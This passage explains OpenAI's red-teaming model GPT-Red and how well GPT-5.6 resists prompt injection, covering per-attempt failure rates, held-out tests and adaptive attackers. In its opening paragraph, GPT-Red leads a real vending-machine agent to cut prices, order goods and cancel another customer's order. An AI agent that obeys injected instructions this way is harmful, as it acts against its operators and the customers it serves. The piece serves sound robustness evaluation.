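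GPT-Red also worked outside a benchmark. OpenAI used it against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. By the first inference, these three successes are enough to show the agent had a weakness.

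### What a 0.05% failure rate shows

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and several previous models on attacks from earlier versions of it. One kind of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are attacks placed in the conversation rather than in outside material.

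This is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol resists the kinds of direct attack that GPT-Red writes. But GPT-Red's 0.05% success rate is per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that received a million such attacks would fail about 500 times.

The 0.05% figure is much weaker evidence about other attackers, because GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks. The *GPT-Red* preprint includes harder tests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also left some collections of tasks, and all of agentic coding, out of training and tested the model on those. Between 11% and just under 50% of attacks succeeded on these tests. Some of the apparent successes may come from unclear tasks or scoring errors, but the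 gap between these results and 0.05% shows how much the choice of attacks affects the measured success rate.

Results from an outside attacker also show that OpenAI's figure for direct injections doesn't represent the whole GPT-5.6 series or prompt injection in general. The staged attacker of Yin and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5.6-Sol in 7.3% of cases within ten attempts, although it had never trained against that model. It succeeded in nearly all cases against GPT-5.6-Luna, one of its training targets. These attacks were injections in outside material, so the rates don't contradict OpenAI's figure.

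An attack result also depends on whether the attacker was trained before or after the defence. GPT-Red finished training before OpenAI used it to harden GPT-5.6, so it had not trained against the new model's defences. In a repeat of the competition scenarios, it could test drafts on GPT-5.6 and still succeeded less than 4% of the time. This is a better test because GPT-Red could adapt its prompts, though its weights did not change.

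A stronger test would be to continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, or to have another group train an attacker from a different starting point. Such training more than doubled the staged attacker's success rate against Muse-Spark-1.2.
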